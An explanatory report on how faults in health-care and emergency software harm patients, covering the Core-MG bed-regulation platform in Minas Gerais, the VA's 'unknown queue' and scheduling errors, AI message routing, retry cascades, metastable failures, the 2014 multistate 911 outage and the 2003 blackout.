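The state planned to use AI in the bed search and in triage, but none of these documents confirms that an AI model produced the priority scores in use in June. A fixed formula that adds up points for age, blood pressure and test results could also have produced them. The difference matters mainly to an investigator, who could recalculate a formula's scores by hand from the hospital's entries but would have to run a trained model on many past cases to find its errors.

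### The death of Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a psychologist, entered hospital on 2 June 2026 with what doctors believed were gallstones. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* relays the family's account from the Brazilian news programme MG1. Molina's condition worsened quickly at a hospital in the small town of São João Nepomuceno, and her family went to court to get her into intensive care sooner. They say she waited five days for a bed 300 kilometres away. She died hours after reaching it. The listed cause was septic shock, though the family said doctors were still investigating whether other conditions, such as botulism, had contributed.

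Her twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, blames the score. She told MG1 that Molina "would have been a 10" but that the system "only accepted her as a 6.8". In a longer version of the interview in IBTimes UK, Furtado said that a patient at 8, or even at 6.9, would go ahead of her sister, and that the platform would not accept a higher severity because of the test results it kept receiving. The health department replied that Molina's registration was immediate, that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing care or finding beds, and that the choice of bed depends on a patient's clinical needs as well as on distance.

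Furtado also said that the bedside doctor no longer decides whether a patient is seriously ill, because "the Core" does. That name refers to both the software and the office in Belo Horizonte where the regulating doctors work, so her complaint could be about either. Under SUSfácil, regulating doctors also chose where patients went. The press accounts don't make clear whether a regulating doctor read Molina's file and left her score at 6.8, or whether no doctor was able to raise it. In the first case, that doctor shares responsibility for the score. In the second, the reassessment that the state describes did not work for Molina.

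IBTimes UK also reports that the family is suing, while Gizmodo mentions only the court request for a faster transfer. The number of deaths linked to the platform is unclear too. *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026) mentions a mother of twins from the town of Mar de Espanha who died while seeking a neurological intensive care bed. A request for a public hearing, approved by the city council on 17 June (Câmara Municipal de Juiz de Fora, 2026), cites news reports that connect the new system with the death of a patient from the same town. The request doesn't name her, and she may be Molina, so there may have been only one death.

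### The lawsuit and the hearing

Juiz de Fora, whose hospitals take complex cases from the state's south-east, sued the state on 9 June. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports the city's argument that the state changed platforms without properly transferring the old system's data, which made it harder to manage queues and refer patients. The city's health secretary said that more than 700 people had recently arrived outside the normal referral process within days, when the city was already short of beds. The city wants the court to make the state restore orderly referrals and investigate the effects of the change. The state's lawyers declined to comment on a pending case, and the government did not answer the outlet's questions about data migration.

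The state legislature's human rights committee held a hearing on 1 July. Beforehand, *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas* (2026) listed complaints including faulty integration and vacancies that disappeared from the system. At the hearing, legislator Bella Gonçalves objected that the state had presented no tests showing that the platform was safe, as *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports. Prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes said that the platform held inconsistent information about which procedures each hospital could perform, so patients might go to hospitals without the right equipment or specialists. She had also heard that staff had trouble registering people without identity documents.

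Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte who once coordinated SUSfácil in the area around the capital, said patients had already gone to unsuitable hospitals. He said regulating doctors had no part in developing the platform, received too little training and had to work with state and city systems that did not connect well. The State Health Council had wanted the state to start in regions with less demand, but the health department did not follow that advice.

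Silva also called the launch rushed. FUNPEC's schedule from July 2025 allowed 24 months for development, and Core-MG went live about ten months later. This doesn't by itself show that the launch was rushed, because the schedule also covered modules for surgery, dialysis and cancer treatment, which the state could have left for later.

Lopes, answering for the state, said that hospitals could register patients without documents and promised to check the prosecutors' reports. She also acknowledged that staff with only secondary-level training had done some regulation work, though she said this was not the department's current model. If they did this work under Core-MG, someone other than a doctor may have checked the software's first classification for some patients.

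Some of the problems later eased. In June, officials in towns around Passos, in the south-west of the state, complained to the newspaper Folha da Manhã about slow transfers and about patients going to distant cities when closer care was available. When the newspaper surveyed four town halls in August, they reported better communication with Belo Horizonte. But severe, orthopaedic and complex cases still faced long waits, and hospitals were full. A health workers' union had asked the state's audit court to examine the project's estimated cost of R$23 million. As of early December 2026, no audit findings, ruling in the city's lawsuit or official inquiry into Molina's death appear to have become public.

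### The state's figures

By the state's account, Core-MG handled more than 120,000 patients in its first month, and daily requests rose from about 2,500 to about 4,500. Deaths were 36% lower than in the same period a year earlier, under SUSfácil. Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública* reports that the average time in the regulation queue fell from 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes. If these figures mean what they seem to, the change saved many lives, and only a large number of wrongly ranked patients would outweigh that.

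However, the state seems to have changed what it counts when it changed the software. The 1.3 million requests in 2023 come to about 3,560 a day, far more than the 2,500 it now gives for the old system. Demand is unlikely to have fallen by 30%, since the state says it commissioned the new platform partly because requests were rising. In the first two weeks, Core-MG recorded 451 more requests a day than SUSfácil but only 118 more admissions, and those figures included patients carried over from the old system.

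Extra requests can lower the average wait even if no patient is served faster. Suppose the 2,000 additional requests a day were simple cases that took 30 minutes each, while the original 2,500 still took 2 hours 45 minutes. The average would fall to 1 hour 45 minutes, and that one-hour drop is four-fifths of the improvement the state reports. An average over so many requests also hides the longest waits, since one patient a day who waited five days would add less than two minutes to it.

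Adding simple cases to the queue cannot explain the lower number of deaths, because it does not remove any deaths from the count. Fewer people may really have died. But the two periods may also have differed in how ill the patients were, for example because of a milder flu season, and the state did not adjust for severity. It also did not say which deaths it counted. Molina died after she reached intensive care, so a count of people who died waiting would leave her out. Such a count might also miss any deaths among the 700 people who reached Juiz de Fora outside the normal process.

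Even if deaths really fell, the family's allegation could still be true. If 100 patients died in the earlier period and 64 in the later one, the platform might have saved 36 people and harmed nobody, or faster transfers might have saved 46 people while ten others died because the platform ranked them too low.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the number of deaths among waiting patients, broken down by score and length of wait. Prosecutors said at the July hearing that they could not see even the total. *IA vai decidir sua vez na fila do SUS?* (Pina, 2026) reports that Brazil also has no consolidated count of how many people are waiting nationwide, although presidential candidates of left and right have proposed using AI in public health care, including to order queues by clinical risk.

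### What a wrong score could explain

A priority score affects which patient goes first when several need the same bed. It does not add beds or correct the records of what each hospital can treat, so it could explain only some of the reported problems.

| Reported problem | Could a wrong score cause it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Molina's five-day wait | Yes, if less urgent patients took beds that suited her | No suitable bed; late or missing test results |
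| Patients going to unsuitable hospitals | No | Wrong records of what hospitals can treat |
| Transfers to distant cities | Only if a low rank cost the patient a closer bed | Full hospitals nearby; poor data on local beds |
| Vacancies disappearing from the system | No | Faulty links between state, city and hospital software |
| 700 arrivals outside the normal process | Only indirectly, if doctors stopped trusting the queue | Poor data migration; slow replies |
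| Long waits for complex cases in August | For some patients, but not for the whole group | Too few beds and specialists |

Most of these reports describe problems with data, integration or capacity, which better scores would not have fixed. Juiz de Fora's shortage of beds also has causes outside the software. On 23 November, prosecutors sued the city itself over payments to private hospitals that treat public patients. *Com dívida de R$ 43,4 milhões e crise nos hospitais do SUS* (Lima, 2026) reports a debt of R$43.4 million and stoppages that had already disrupted care in a network serving 94 towns. The lawsuit came five months after Molina's death, so it does not explain her wait. But a priority score cannot get patients into a hospital that has stopped admitting them because it has not been paid.

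The score delayed Molina only if a 10 would have got her a bed sooner. To check this, an investigator could list every suitable intensive care bed that became free during those five days and see who received it. If some went to patients who were less ill, her low score probably delayed her. If no suitable bed became free, or if each went to someone at least as ill, a higher score would not have helped.

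In the first case, the investigator would also have to compare her medical chart with what the hospital entered in Core-MG. If the chart showed her getting worse but the entries did not, the fault lay in data entry. If the entries also showed her decline but the score stayed at 6.8, the fault lay in the scoring or in the doctors' reassessment. These records should exist, since FUNPEC's specification required traceable data that nobody could alter afterwards, and the state promotes traceable requests as one of Core-MG's advantages.

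## How routing errors lose patients without warning

A routing error can send a patient's request where nobody looks, whereas a request with too low a priority score stays in the queue, where somebody can find it and move it up. A silent loss occurs when a request fails to arrive and its sender sees no sign of failure. The doctor who sent it assumes that another department is dealing with it, and that department has no reason to expect it.

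Hospitals usually recover from a crash faster, because everyone notices it. Suppose a hospital sends 100 orders a day for scans and appointments. If the ordering system fails for a whole day, staff switch to telephones and paper, and at worst 100 patients lose a day each. Now suppose the system keeps running but loses one order a day, and nobody discovers this for 200 days. By then 200 orders are missing, for an average of 100 days each, so patients have lost about 20,000 days between them. The crash stopped 100 times as many orders a day, but the silent fault caused 200 times as much delay. (On an emergency line, where minutes matter, the crash could still be worse.)

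Some of the 200 patients would call to ask what had happened to their appointments, and their calls might expose the fault. But a hospital that relies on these calls will be slowest to find the patients least likely to make them, such as those who are confused, homeless or severely depressed.

### The unknown queue

The best-documented case comes from the electronic health record that Leveson and Powell criticised. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, bought it from Cerner, which Oracle took over in 2022. On 24 October 2020, Mann-Grandstaff in Spokane, Washington, became the first hospital to use the full system. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG), explains how the software lost orders there.

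To order a follow-up appointment, a clinician chose a location from a drop-down menu. Cerner had matched each type of order to particular locations, but the menu listed every location in the hospital. If the clinician picked one that didn't match the order, the software accepted the order, showed it as successfully placed, and stored it in a list called the unknown queue. No alert appeared, and the clinic received nothing. The hospital's staff didn't know about the list and couldn't open it.

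VA's old system alerted clinicians who entered an invalid order and would not let them sign it. The same mistake therefore took a few seconds to fix in the old system but could delay a patient's care by months in the new one.

A radiology technician reported the fault four days after the launch, because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders from the changeover between the two systems. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, made up of 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others, including appointments, heart tests and referrals. One patient had 29 orders in the queue.

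Fixing the problem took much longer than finding it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | The technician reports the first lost order |
| June 2021 | VA's health service begins checking patients for harm |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing unmatched locations from the menu |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for clinicians who choose an unmatched location |
| March 2022 | Hospital staff can list the orders in the queue themselves |
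| 16 May 2022 | Inspectors find 206 orders in the queue |
| 23 June 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders across six medical centres |

The alert, which would have shown the loss to the person best able to correct it, came 16 months after the first report. Until March 2022, the hospital depended on a Cerner employee to send a daily list of stuck orders, and staff had to cancel and re-enter each one by hand.

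Clinicians from the health service did 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. That is about one in nine assessments, but the same rate may not hold for all 11,000 orders, most of which were for X-rays and other scans. The inspectors did not independently verify the health service's data.

One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran in their 60s with depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered another appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, so nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park with a plan for suicide and a razor in hand. The patient let the responder send help and was admitted to a psychiatric ward.

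Some of the harm may be worse than the health service rated it. The service defines minor harm as involving no injury, and it gave that rating to the case of a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for treatment at a pharmacy clinic. Shortly before the appointment, a doctor found that the diabetes was still uncontrolled and had led to chronic kidney disease. The delay may not have caused the kidney disease, but it is hard to be confident that it caused no injury.

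The staff who assessed these patients and repaired their orders spent more than 1,000 hours on the work.

### What the deputy secretary disputed

Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, accepted the inspectors' two recommendations but objected to much of their draft. He argued that the queue was a failsafe, designed to catch orders the software could not deliver so that staff could correct them. He also called one VA official's comparison to a post office that stuffs "undeliverable mail behind a bush" inflammatory and misleading.

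The inspectors agreed that the queue worked as designed and stopped calling it a "dysfunction" in their final report, but they maintained that its design and operation had led to harm. Remy had some support from hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest, who wanted to keep the queue and said it made veterans safer now that they knew how to use it. Keeping an undeliverable order in a list is certainly better than losing it. The inspectors replied that keeping or abolishing the queue was a false choice, and their evidence supports them. Patients came to harm because clinicians got no alert and nobody checked the list, and VA could fix both problems without abolishing the queue.

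VA OIG found no evidence for Remy's claim that human error, such as mistakes in data entry, caused most unfilled orders. Clinicians did choose the wrong locations, but the software listed those locations as options and then displayed confirmation that the orders had gone through.

Remy also wanted to exclude the radiology orders, which he said clinicians had created by mistake for walk-in patients. He said the other 2,512 built up over six weeks in which staff did not clear the backlog and Cerner did not remind them to. The inspectors replied that radiology staff had to deal with every disputed order. If Remy was right, the total would fall by about three-quarters, but the 149 cases of harm would remain, because clinicians identified them from individual patients' records.

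The two sides also disagreed about who had known of the queue. Remy cited meeting minutes from January 2020 and a workshop Cerner held before the launch. But the official who had supposedly approved the queue and that official's supervisor both told the inspectors that they had not known of it before the launch. Cerner's other customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a help forum since 2014.

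The best-known discrepancy is between two figures from 23 June 2022. The head of the records programme told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had counted 522 that morning. Remy's letter shows that the average was for the Spokane hospital alone, which he said had only five orders in the queue that day. If both counts are right, the other five centres had about 517. Spokane's average had fallen from 1,221 in December 2020, so it had learned to manage the queue. But the 517 orders elsewhere support the inspectors' concern that every new hospital would have to do the same.

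### A missed appointment in Columbus

The inspectors had closed their recommendations on the unknown queue by February 2023. By then, a different routing fault in the same software had contributed to a death. VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes the case, counting days from the patient's return to VA care in Columbus, Ohio, in spring 2022. The patient was in their twenties or early thirties and had a history of severe depression, suicide attempts and inhalant use.

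The patient saw a psychologist on day 3 and missed the next appointment on day 14. That day the psychologist and an assistant each left a voicemail, and the assistant sent a letter. VA's rules required three calls on separate days and a letter. The assistant marked the appointment as a "no show", which should have placed the patient in a queue that prompts schedulers to keep trying. The entry never reached the queue, and nobody made the remaining calls.

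The patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose on day 56. An administrator noticed that no-shows were missing from the queue and reported the fault on day 64. The clinic's leaders received a list of affected patients on day 121, and on day 136 a funeral home told the clinic that this patient was dead.

VA OIG attributes the missing calls to the software. It concludes that the lack of contact may have contributed to the patient's withdrawal from treatment and, ultimately, to the relapse and death. The inspectors also found serious failings in the patient's care:

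- The psychologist, who was not yet licensed, did not thoroughly evaluate or address the patient's severe depression, and the supervisor did not ensure that anyone followed up the patient's request for medication.
- A nurse practitioner did not take a full mental health history or ask why the patient wanted to restart medication.
- In 2021 staff had failed to send the monthly supportive messages that VA requires for at least a year after it removes a patient's high-risk flag.

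It is hard to say whether two more calls would have saved the patient. Staff had often failed to reach the patient by phone in 2021. On day 45 an assistant called and wrote about a separate missed appointment in primary care, and the patient died 11 days later. But the patient had just asked for help, so a call in the third week might have been more successful than those in 2021. The software removed one chance to regain contact with someone whose care was already inadequate.

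In May 2022, after the missed appointment, VA lowered the number of documented contact attempts it required from hospitals on the new system to two. The official responsible said that the software did not readily track attempts for each appointment and that the reduction was meant to "make this workable". The two voicemails and the letter on day 14 might have satisfied the new rule, in which case an audit would have found nothing wrong with the follow-up.

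### Other lost appointments and the 2026 rollout

A third queue had a similar fault. When a clinician took leave, the software was supposed to move that clinician's appointments to a "displaced" queue for rescheduling. VA OIG's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024) found 28 reports of appointments that never reached this queue or vanished from it. The reports came from four of the five hospitals then on the system. One mentioned an earlier incident in which staff lost almost 200 of one clinician's appointments. Some schedulers took screenshots of every affected appointment in case it disappeared. Some patients turned up for appointments that schedulers had not known to move. The inspectors could not determine how many patients the fault had affected, because VA had no data on appointments that should have reached the queue but did not.

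VA planned updates for February and April 2024 to fix this. That September, VA OIG's *Facility Leaders and Staff Have Concerns about VA's New Electronic Health Record* (2024) reported that staff in southern Oregon still lacked the alerts that help clinicians follow up on unsigned orders and abnormal test results. In February 2025 the acting inspector general told Congress that the system still had faults in handling schedule changes and missed appointments. Donovan Smith and Butler report his testimony in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*. They also describe a nurse in Spokane who kept her own spreadsheet of appointments because reminders had disappeared from the system, and a Columbus patient who died after a missed appointment did not reach the list. The clinical details differ from those in the inspectors' report, so this may be a second death.

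By August 2025, VA had recorded 4,601 cases in which the new system played a role in harm, according to Donovan Smith and Butler. These cases cover every kind of fault, not just lost orders. A VA spokesman said that more than 99% involved no actual harm and that staff had followed instructions to flag every potential issue. That would leave at most 46 harmful cases, but VA had classified 56 as major or catastrophic. If the spokesman is right, VA misclassified some of its most serious cases as well as the mild ones.

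VA OIG (2025) still lists the unknown queue among the system's failings, but the list is a history of past findings and doesn't show that the fault persists. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* reported in January 2026 that VA had yet to fully implement 32 of the inspector general's recommendations. The rollout resumed anyway at four Michigan sites on 11 April, according to Pegouske's announcement for VA, *History is Made as Michigan Sites Go-Live with EHR*.

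The rollout is now much faster. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 Senate testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that VA added 13 medical centres in six months of 2026 and plans 26 more in 2027. The first six took almost three and a half years. VA officials told the auditors that the Michigan centres were generally meeting their performance targets. This is encouraging, but a centre could meet a target for patient visits, for example, while a small share of its orders went missing.

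Doubts about safety also remain. In an August 2026 letter to the VA secretary, Congressman Baumgartner (2026) acknowledged progress but listed inspector general recommendations still open, including two from an audit of major performance incidents. In November, Oliverio (2026) reported a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company had laid her off for warning about inadequate training and unresolved clinical problems. Neither the letter nor the allegation shows that the new sites are losing orders.

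### Misdirected letters in England

In England, a much larger backlog built up in a service where people did the sorting. When a hospital letter reached a family doctor whose patient had moved, the practice could return it to NHS Shared Business Services, a company part-owned by the Department of Health, which was supposed to forward it to the right practice. In 2017, Britain's National Audit Office found about 709,000 unprocessed items. The company knew of a risk to patients in January 2014 but did not tell the government until March 2016.

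As in Spokane, nobody outside the service had a reason to look. The hospital had posted the letter, the first practice had passed it on, and the new practice did not know it existed. By the end of May 2017, reviewers had identified 1,788 cases of potential harm but had confirmed harm in none of them. That is about one potential case per 400 items, compared with one in nine in Spokane. The two rates measure different things, because the VA clinicians assessed requests for care, whereas much of a doctor's mail only records care already given.

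### When a classifier picks the destination

The losses at VA and in England did not involve AI. VA's software followed fixed rules, and people handled the English letters. These cases therefore show how silent loss affects patients, but not how often an AI router would cause it.

The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's members in Northern California, already uses language-processing AI to label patients' messages so that other staff can deal with some of them before they reach a doctor. This is sensible, because doctors receive many messages that a scheduler or pharmacist could answer. But a wrong label can keep an urgent message away from the doctor.

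A fixed-rule router can detect that an order matches no destination. Cerner's software handled such orders badly, but at least it put them all in one place. A classifier trained on past examples usually scores every destination and picks the one with the highest score. Unless its designers add an option to leave a message unrouted, it sends every message somewhere, including messages unlike any it was trained on.

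Suppose a patient writes, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? The stairs are giving me chest pain again." The classifier plausibly sends the message to the scheduling team. A scheduler finds a slot the following week and the patient receives a confirmation, so the task looks complete to everyone involved. Counting messages in and out could have exposed the unknown queue, but here it would show nothing missing. The same problem arises when a router sends a request to an unsuitable AI model that still returns a fluent answer.

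Ordinary software has already produced a plausible wrong answer of this kind. Donovan Smith and Butler describe the case of Raymond Sands, a 77-year-old veteran with lung cancer who needed antibiotics in September 2022. When his wife asked about them, a VA employee said they were in the mail and gave her a tracking number. The number was for another veteran's package, bound for Washington State, while Sands's antibiotics were still at a VA pharmacy in Columbus. He received antibiotics in hospital after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later. VA classified the delay as catastrophic, though Sands was already very ill. If the system had shown no tracking number, his wife or the employee might have kept asking.

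When a classifier misroutes a message, a person usually still reads it, unlike a message in the unknown queue. A scheduler who reads it might notice the words "chest pain" and call a nurse. How often this happens depends on their training and workload, and it will happen less often if another AI model answers the message.

Designers can also have the classifier pass messages to a person when its top score is low. Suppose it handles 1,000 messages a day and misroutes 20. If staff read the 50 with the lowest scores and catch 12 of the errors, the other 8 still go to the wrong place because their scores were too high to be flagged. The 50 messages also form a new queue, where patients can be missed if nobody has time to read it.

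A classifier's errors are also harder to repair. At Spokane, Cerner could remove each unmatched location from the menu, and at Columbus the company could search its records for every no-show that had missed the queue. A classifier's mistakes may share no feature that staff could search for. To find the affected patients, staff would have to reread old messages or have another model do so, and that model might make some of the same mistakes.

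It therefore matters whether a hospital can collect reports of AI errors. According to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, the inspector general found that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. A later inspection, covered by FedScoop, found that VA had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight and had limited ability to monitor the tools' errors. These tools answer questions and draft text rather than route messages. The technician in Spokane could report a missing order to a service desk, which found 2,000 more the next day. A scheduler who notices one misrouted message would similarly need somewhere to report it, and someone there would have to check whether the classifier had misrouted others.

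## How a small fault spreads through overload and shared dependencies

A classifier that misroutes a message harms the patient who wrote it. Other faults in supporting software can reach people who have no direct contact with the faulty part, because its failure makes other parts fail. Engineers call this a cascade. It can spread through overload, when a struggling service attracts extra work, or through a shared dependency, when many services rely on one part. Nearly all the evidence for both comes from ordinary software. One of the incidents below involved an AI model, but the fault began in a database.

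### How retries multiply load

A program that requests data from another program usually tries again if no answer comes within a set time. Most failures are brief, so the second attempt often works. But every retry adds work to a service that may be failing because it is already overloaded.

Suppose each attempt fails with probability f, independently of the others, and the caller makes up to r retries. The caller always makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability f, the third with probability f², and so on. The average number of attempts per request is therefore

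1 + f + f² + … + f^r = (1 − f^(r+1))/(1 − f)

If one attempt in ten fails, letting the caller retry up to twice is well worthwhile, because it adds only 11% more work and cuts the share of requests that fail for good from one in ten to one in a thousand. If every attempt fails, the same retries triple the service's work without any benefit. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker gives the general rule in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) that when every attempt fails, N retries multiply the work by 1 + N.

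Retries multiply load much more when programs call each other in a chain. Suppose a doctor's screen calls a records system, which calls a bed-management program, which calls a triage tool, which calls a database. If the database stops answering and each of the four callers tries three times, one click by the doctor can produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls to the database. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives a figure of 243 for five layers.

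These are worst cases, because if the database still answers some calls, the layers above it often get a successful response and stop retrying. Under the same assumption of independent failures, four layers with three attempts each behave like a single caller that makes up to 81 attempts, so the formula above applies with r = 80.

| Attempts that fail | Calls per request, one layer | Calls per request, four layers |
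|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 56 |
| 100% | 3 | 81 |

Stacked retries are nearly harmless while half the calls succeed, so a test with a mild fault would not reveal the danger. In a real overload, failures are also not independent, because extra calls raise the failure rate, which produces more extra calls and moves the service further down the table. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that can answer 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100. It then refuses 200, and 300 the second after that, although new requests never exceed capacity by more than 1%.

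Programmers can keep retries from worsening an overload in several ways. Callers can wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that they don't all retry at once. Programmers can also let only one layer of the system retry, or give each caller a budget for retries and stop them when it runs out. Brooker simulated such a budget and a "circuit breaker", which stops retries once too many calls fail. When he divided the same traffic among 1,000 callers, each made too few calls for a reliable estimate of the failure rate, so the circuit breakers stopped retries too early and the budgets stopped them too late.

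### Overloads that outlast their cause

An overload sometimes sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. In slides from 2024, the computer scientist Aleksey Charapko gives the example of a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. After a short burst of requests overloads it, the service recovers only if normal demand falls below about 500 requests a second.

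Charapko's numbers fit a simple mechanism. Suppose that callers wait two seconds for an answer and then retry once, and that the service handles requests in the order they arrive and doesn't detect when a caller has given up.

1. For five seconds, 1,500 requests a second arrive. The service answers 1,000 of them, so the queue grows by 500 a second.
2. After four seconds the queue holds 2,000 requests and a new one has to wait more than two seconds. Callers start to give up and send their requests again.
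3. The burst ends, and demand returns to 750 new requests a second. But callers now send each request twice, so 1,500 a second arrive.
4. The queue goes on growing by 500 a second. The service is working at full capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for.

A burst of three seconds would have left 1,500 requests in the queue and a wait of 1.5 seconds. No callers would have retried, and the queue would have cleared in six seconds. After the five-second burst, the queue never clears unless somebody intervenes. Engineers can discard the queued requests, or turn callers away until new requests fall below 500 a second, so that even twice as many fit within capacity.

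The term "metastable failure" comes from Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. They call a service vulnerable if it runs well but could not recover from a large enough shock, as the service in the example does at 750 requests a second. They argue that these failures can happen without a software bug or broken machine, and that the root cause is often a feature added to make the system faster or more reliable. They concede that nobody yet has a systematic way to protect a system against metastable failures it has not had before.

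That first paper relied on simplified examples from Facebook and gave no figures on how common the problem was. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and identify at least 4 among the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors, including hidden bugs, triggered about 45% of them. This is consistent with the claim that the root cause lies elsewhere, since a bug can start an overload that retries then sustain. The longest outage lasted just over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly to end the failure.

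The sample is limited because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, many reports lacked detail, and the researchers marked some cases as only plausible. They found about two dozen cases in hundreds of reports, which suggests that metastable failures are a small share of incidents but a larger share of the worst ones.

Huang and colleagues also explain why companies run vulnerable systems on purpose. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of them. This auxiliary component saves a great deal of money, but if it fails while 3,000 requests a second are arriving, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. The backlogged clinic relied on its sorting tool in much the same way.

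Brooker (2021) praised the first paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in health care and control engineering already knew such problems well. In medicine, they can arise without a computer. Callers who cannot get through to an emergency line dial again, and patients delayed by a backlog may return sicker and need longer appointments. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing theory with simulation to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, which could in principle help hospitals as well as cloud companies.

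### When an optional part holds up the rest

A fault can also cause an overload without any retries. Google describes a server that can work on 1,000 requests at a time. It receives 1,000 a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 are usually in progress. Then 5% of requests stop completing, and the server waits 100 seconds before it abandons each one. It would need room for 5,000 stuck requests at once. Google calculates that about 80% of all requests would then fail, although the original fault affected only 5%. With a time limit of one second, only 50 requests would be stuck at a time, and the other 95% would go through normally.

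Even an unimportant part can cause a wider failure if it hangs. Google advises engineers to test what happens when noncritical parts fail, and gives the example of a search page that waits for spelling suggestions. A hospital records system might similarly wait for an AI priority score before it opens a patient's file. A doctor can treat the patient without the score, but if the system waits too long for scores, doctors may be unable to open any file.

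### The counter that stopped emergency calls

In the United States, routing software sends each 911 call to the emergency call centre that covers the caller's location. By 2014 the company Intrado provided some part of this service to about half of the country's 6,000 centres. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes the outage that followed when a small module at Intrado's hub in Englewood, Colorado, reached its limit.

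Only for call centres that still used an older type of line, the module assigned each call to a line and logged the assignment with a number. The programmers had capped these numbers at 40 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying*. Urgent Communications' *Multistate 911 outage could lead to changes in emergency-calling regulations, operations* reports that an FCC official called the cap "arbitrary". Nobody seems to have considered that a life could depend on the counter.

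The count reached its maximum at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April 2014. The module stopped assigning lines, and callers whose calls needed one heard a busy signal. The first alarms came an hour later. The software labelled them "low level", a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted, and grouped thousands of them into a summary. Intrado understood the extent of the failure around 2 a.m., after CenturyLink, the phone company that had hired it in Washington State, reported an outage there. Both companies then lost time on an outage in Oregon that turned out to be unrelated.

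Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken over at once, but the software didn't switch to it because it didn't detect a serious fault. Staff switched by hand only after they found the cause at about 6 a.m., and service returned almost immediately. By then, 81 call centres in seven states had lost calls, over 11 million people had been at risk of not getting through, and more than 6,600 calls had failed. In the three states with detailed figures, nearly nine in ten calls failed. The FCC found that nobody appeared to have died. The Benton Institute's *FCC Fines CenturyLink and Intrado $17.4 Million For Multi-State 911 Outage* reports that the missed calls included some about domestic violence and assault.

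A centre that loses its calls can normally divert them to a neighbour, but that did not help here because many neighbours depended on the same hub. Callers knew at once that their calls had failed, but the outage looked like a quiet night to the call centres. Some centres in California learned of it only when FCC investigators contacted them. In the case of VA's unknown queue, it was the sender, the clinician who placed the order, who saw no sign of failure.

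TCS, a company that looked up locations for emergency calls made over Comcast's internet phone service, noticed the loss by comparing two counts. It normally received one request when Comcast routed a call and another when the call centre answered and asked for the caller's address. That night the second count fell far below the first, which set off an alarm, so TCS could detect the loss without knowing about the counter. TCS told Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies diverted the calls to a TCS centre more than three hours before Intrado fixed the fault.

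### The alarm program and the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Parts of the US had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to northern Ohio, where the program that warned the utility FirstEnergy's control room of problems had stopped working.

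FirstEnergy's alarm program, which did not control the flow of electricity, stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct data, and operators could still have checked their lines by reading through many separate screens. Alarm systems can be set up to report their own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. The operators didn't know the alarms had stopped, so they assumed all was well and didn't check.

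The stalled program then overloaded the computers around it. Unprocessed data piled up until it overflowed the space reserved for it, and at 2:41 the main server failed. The system automatically moved that server's programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed everything, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff had not asked the control room whether the alarms were working.

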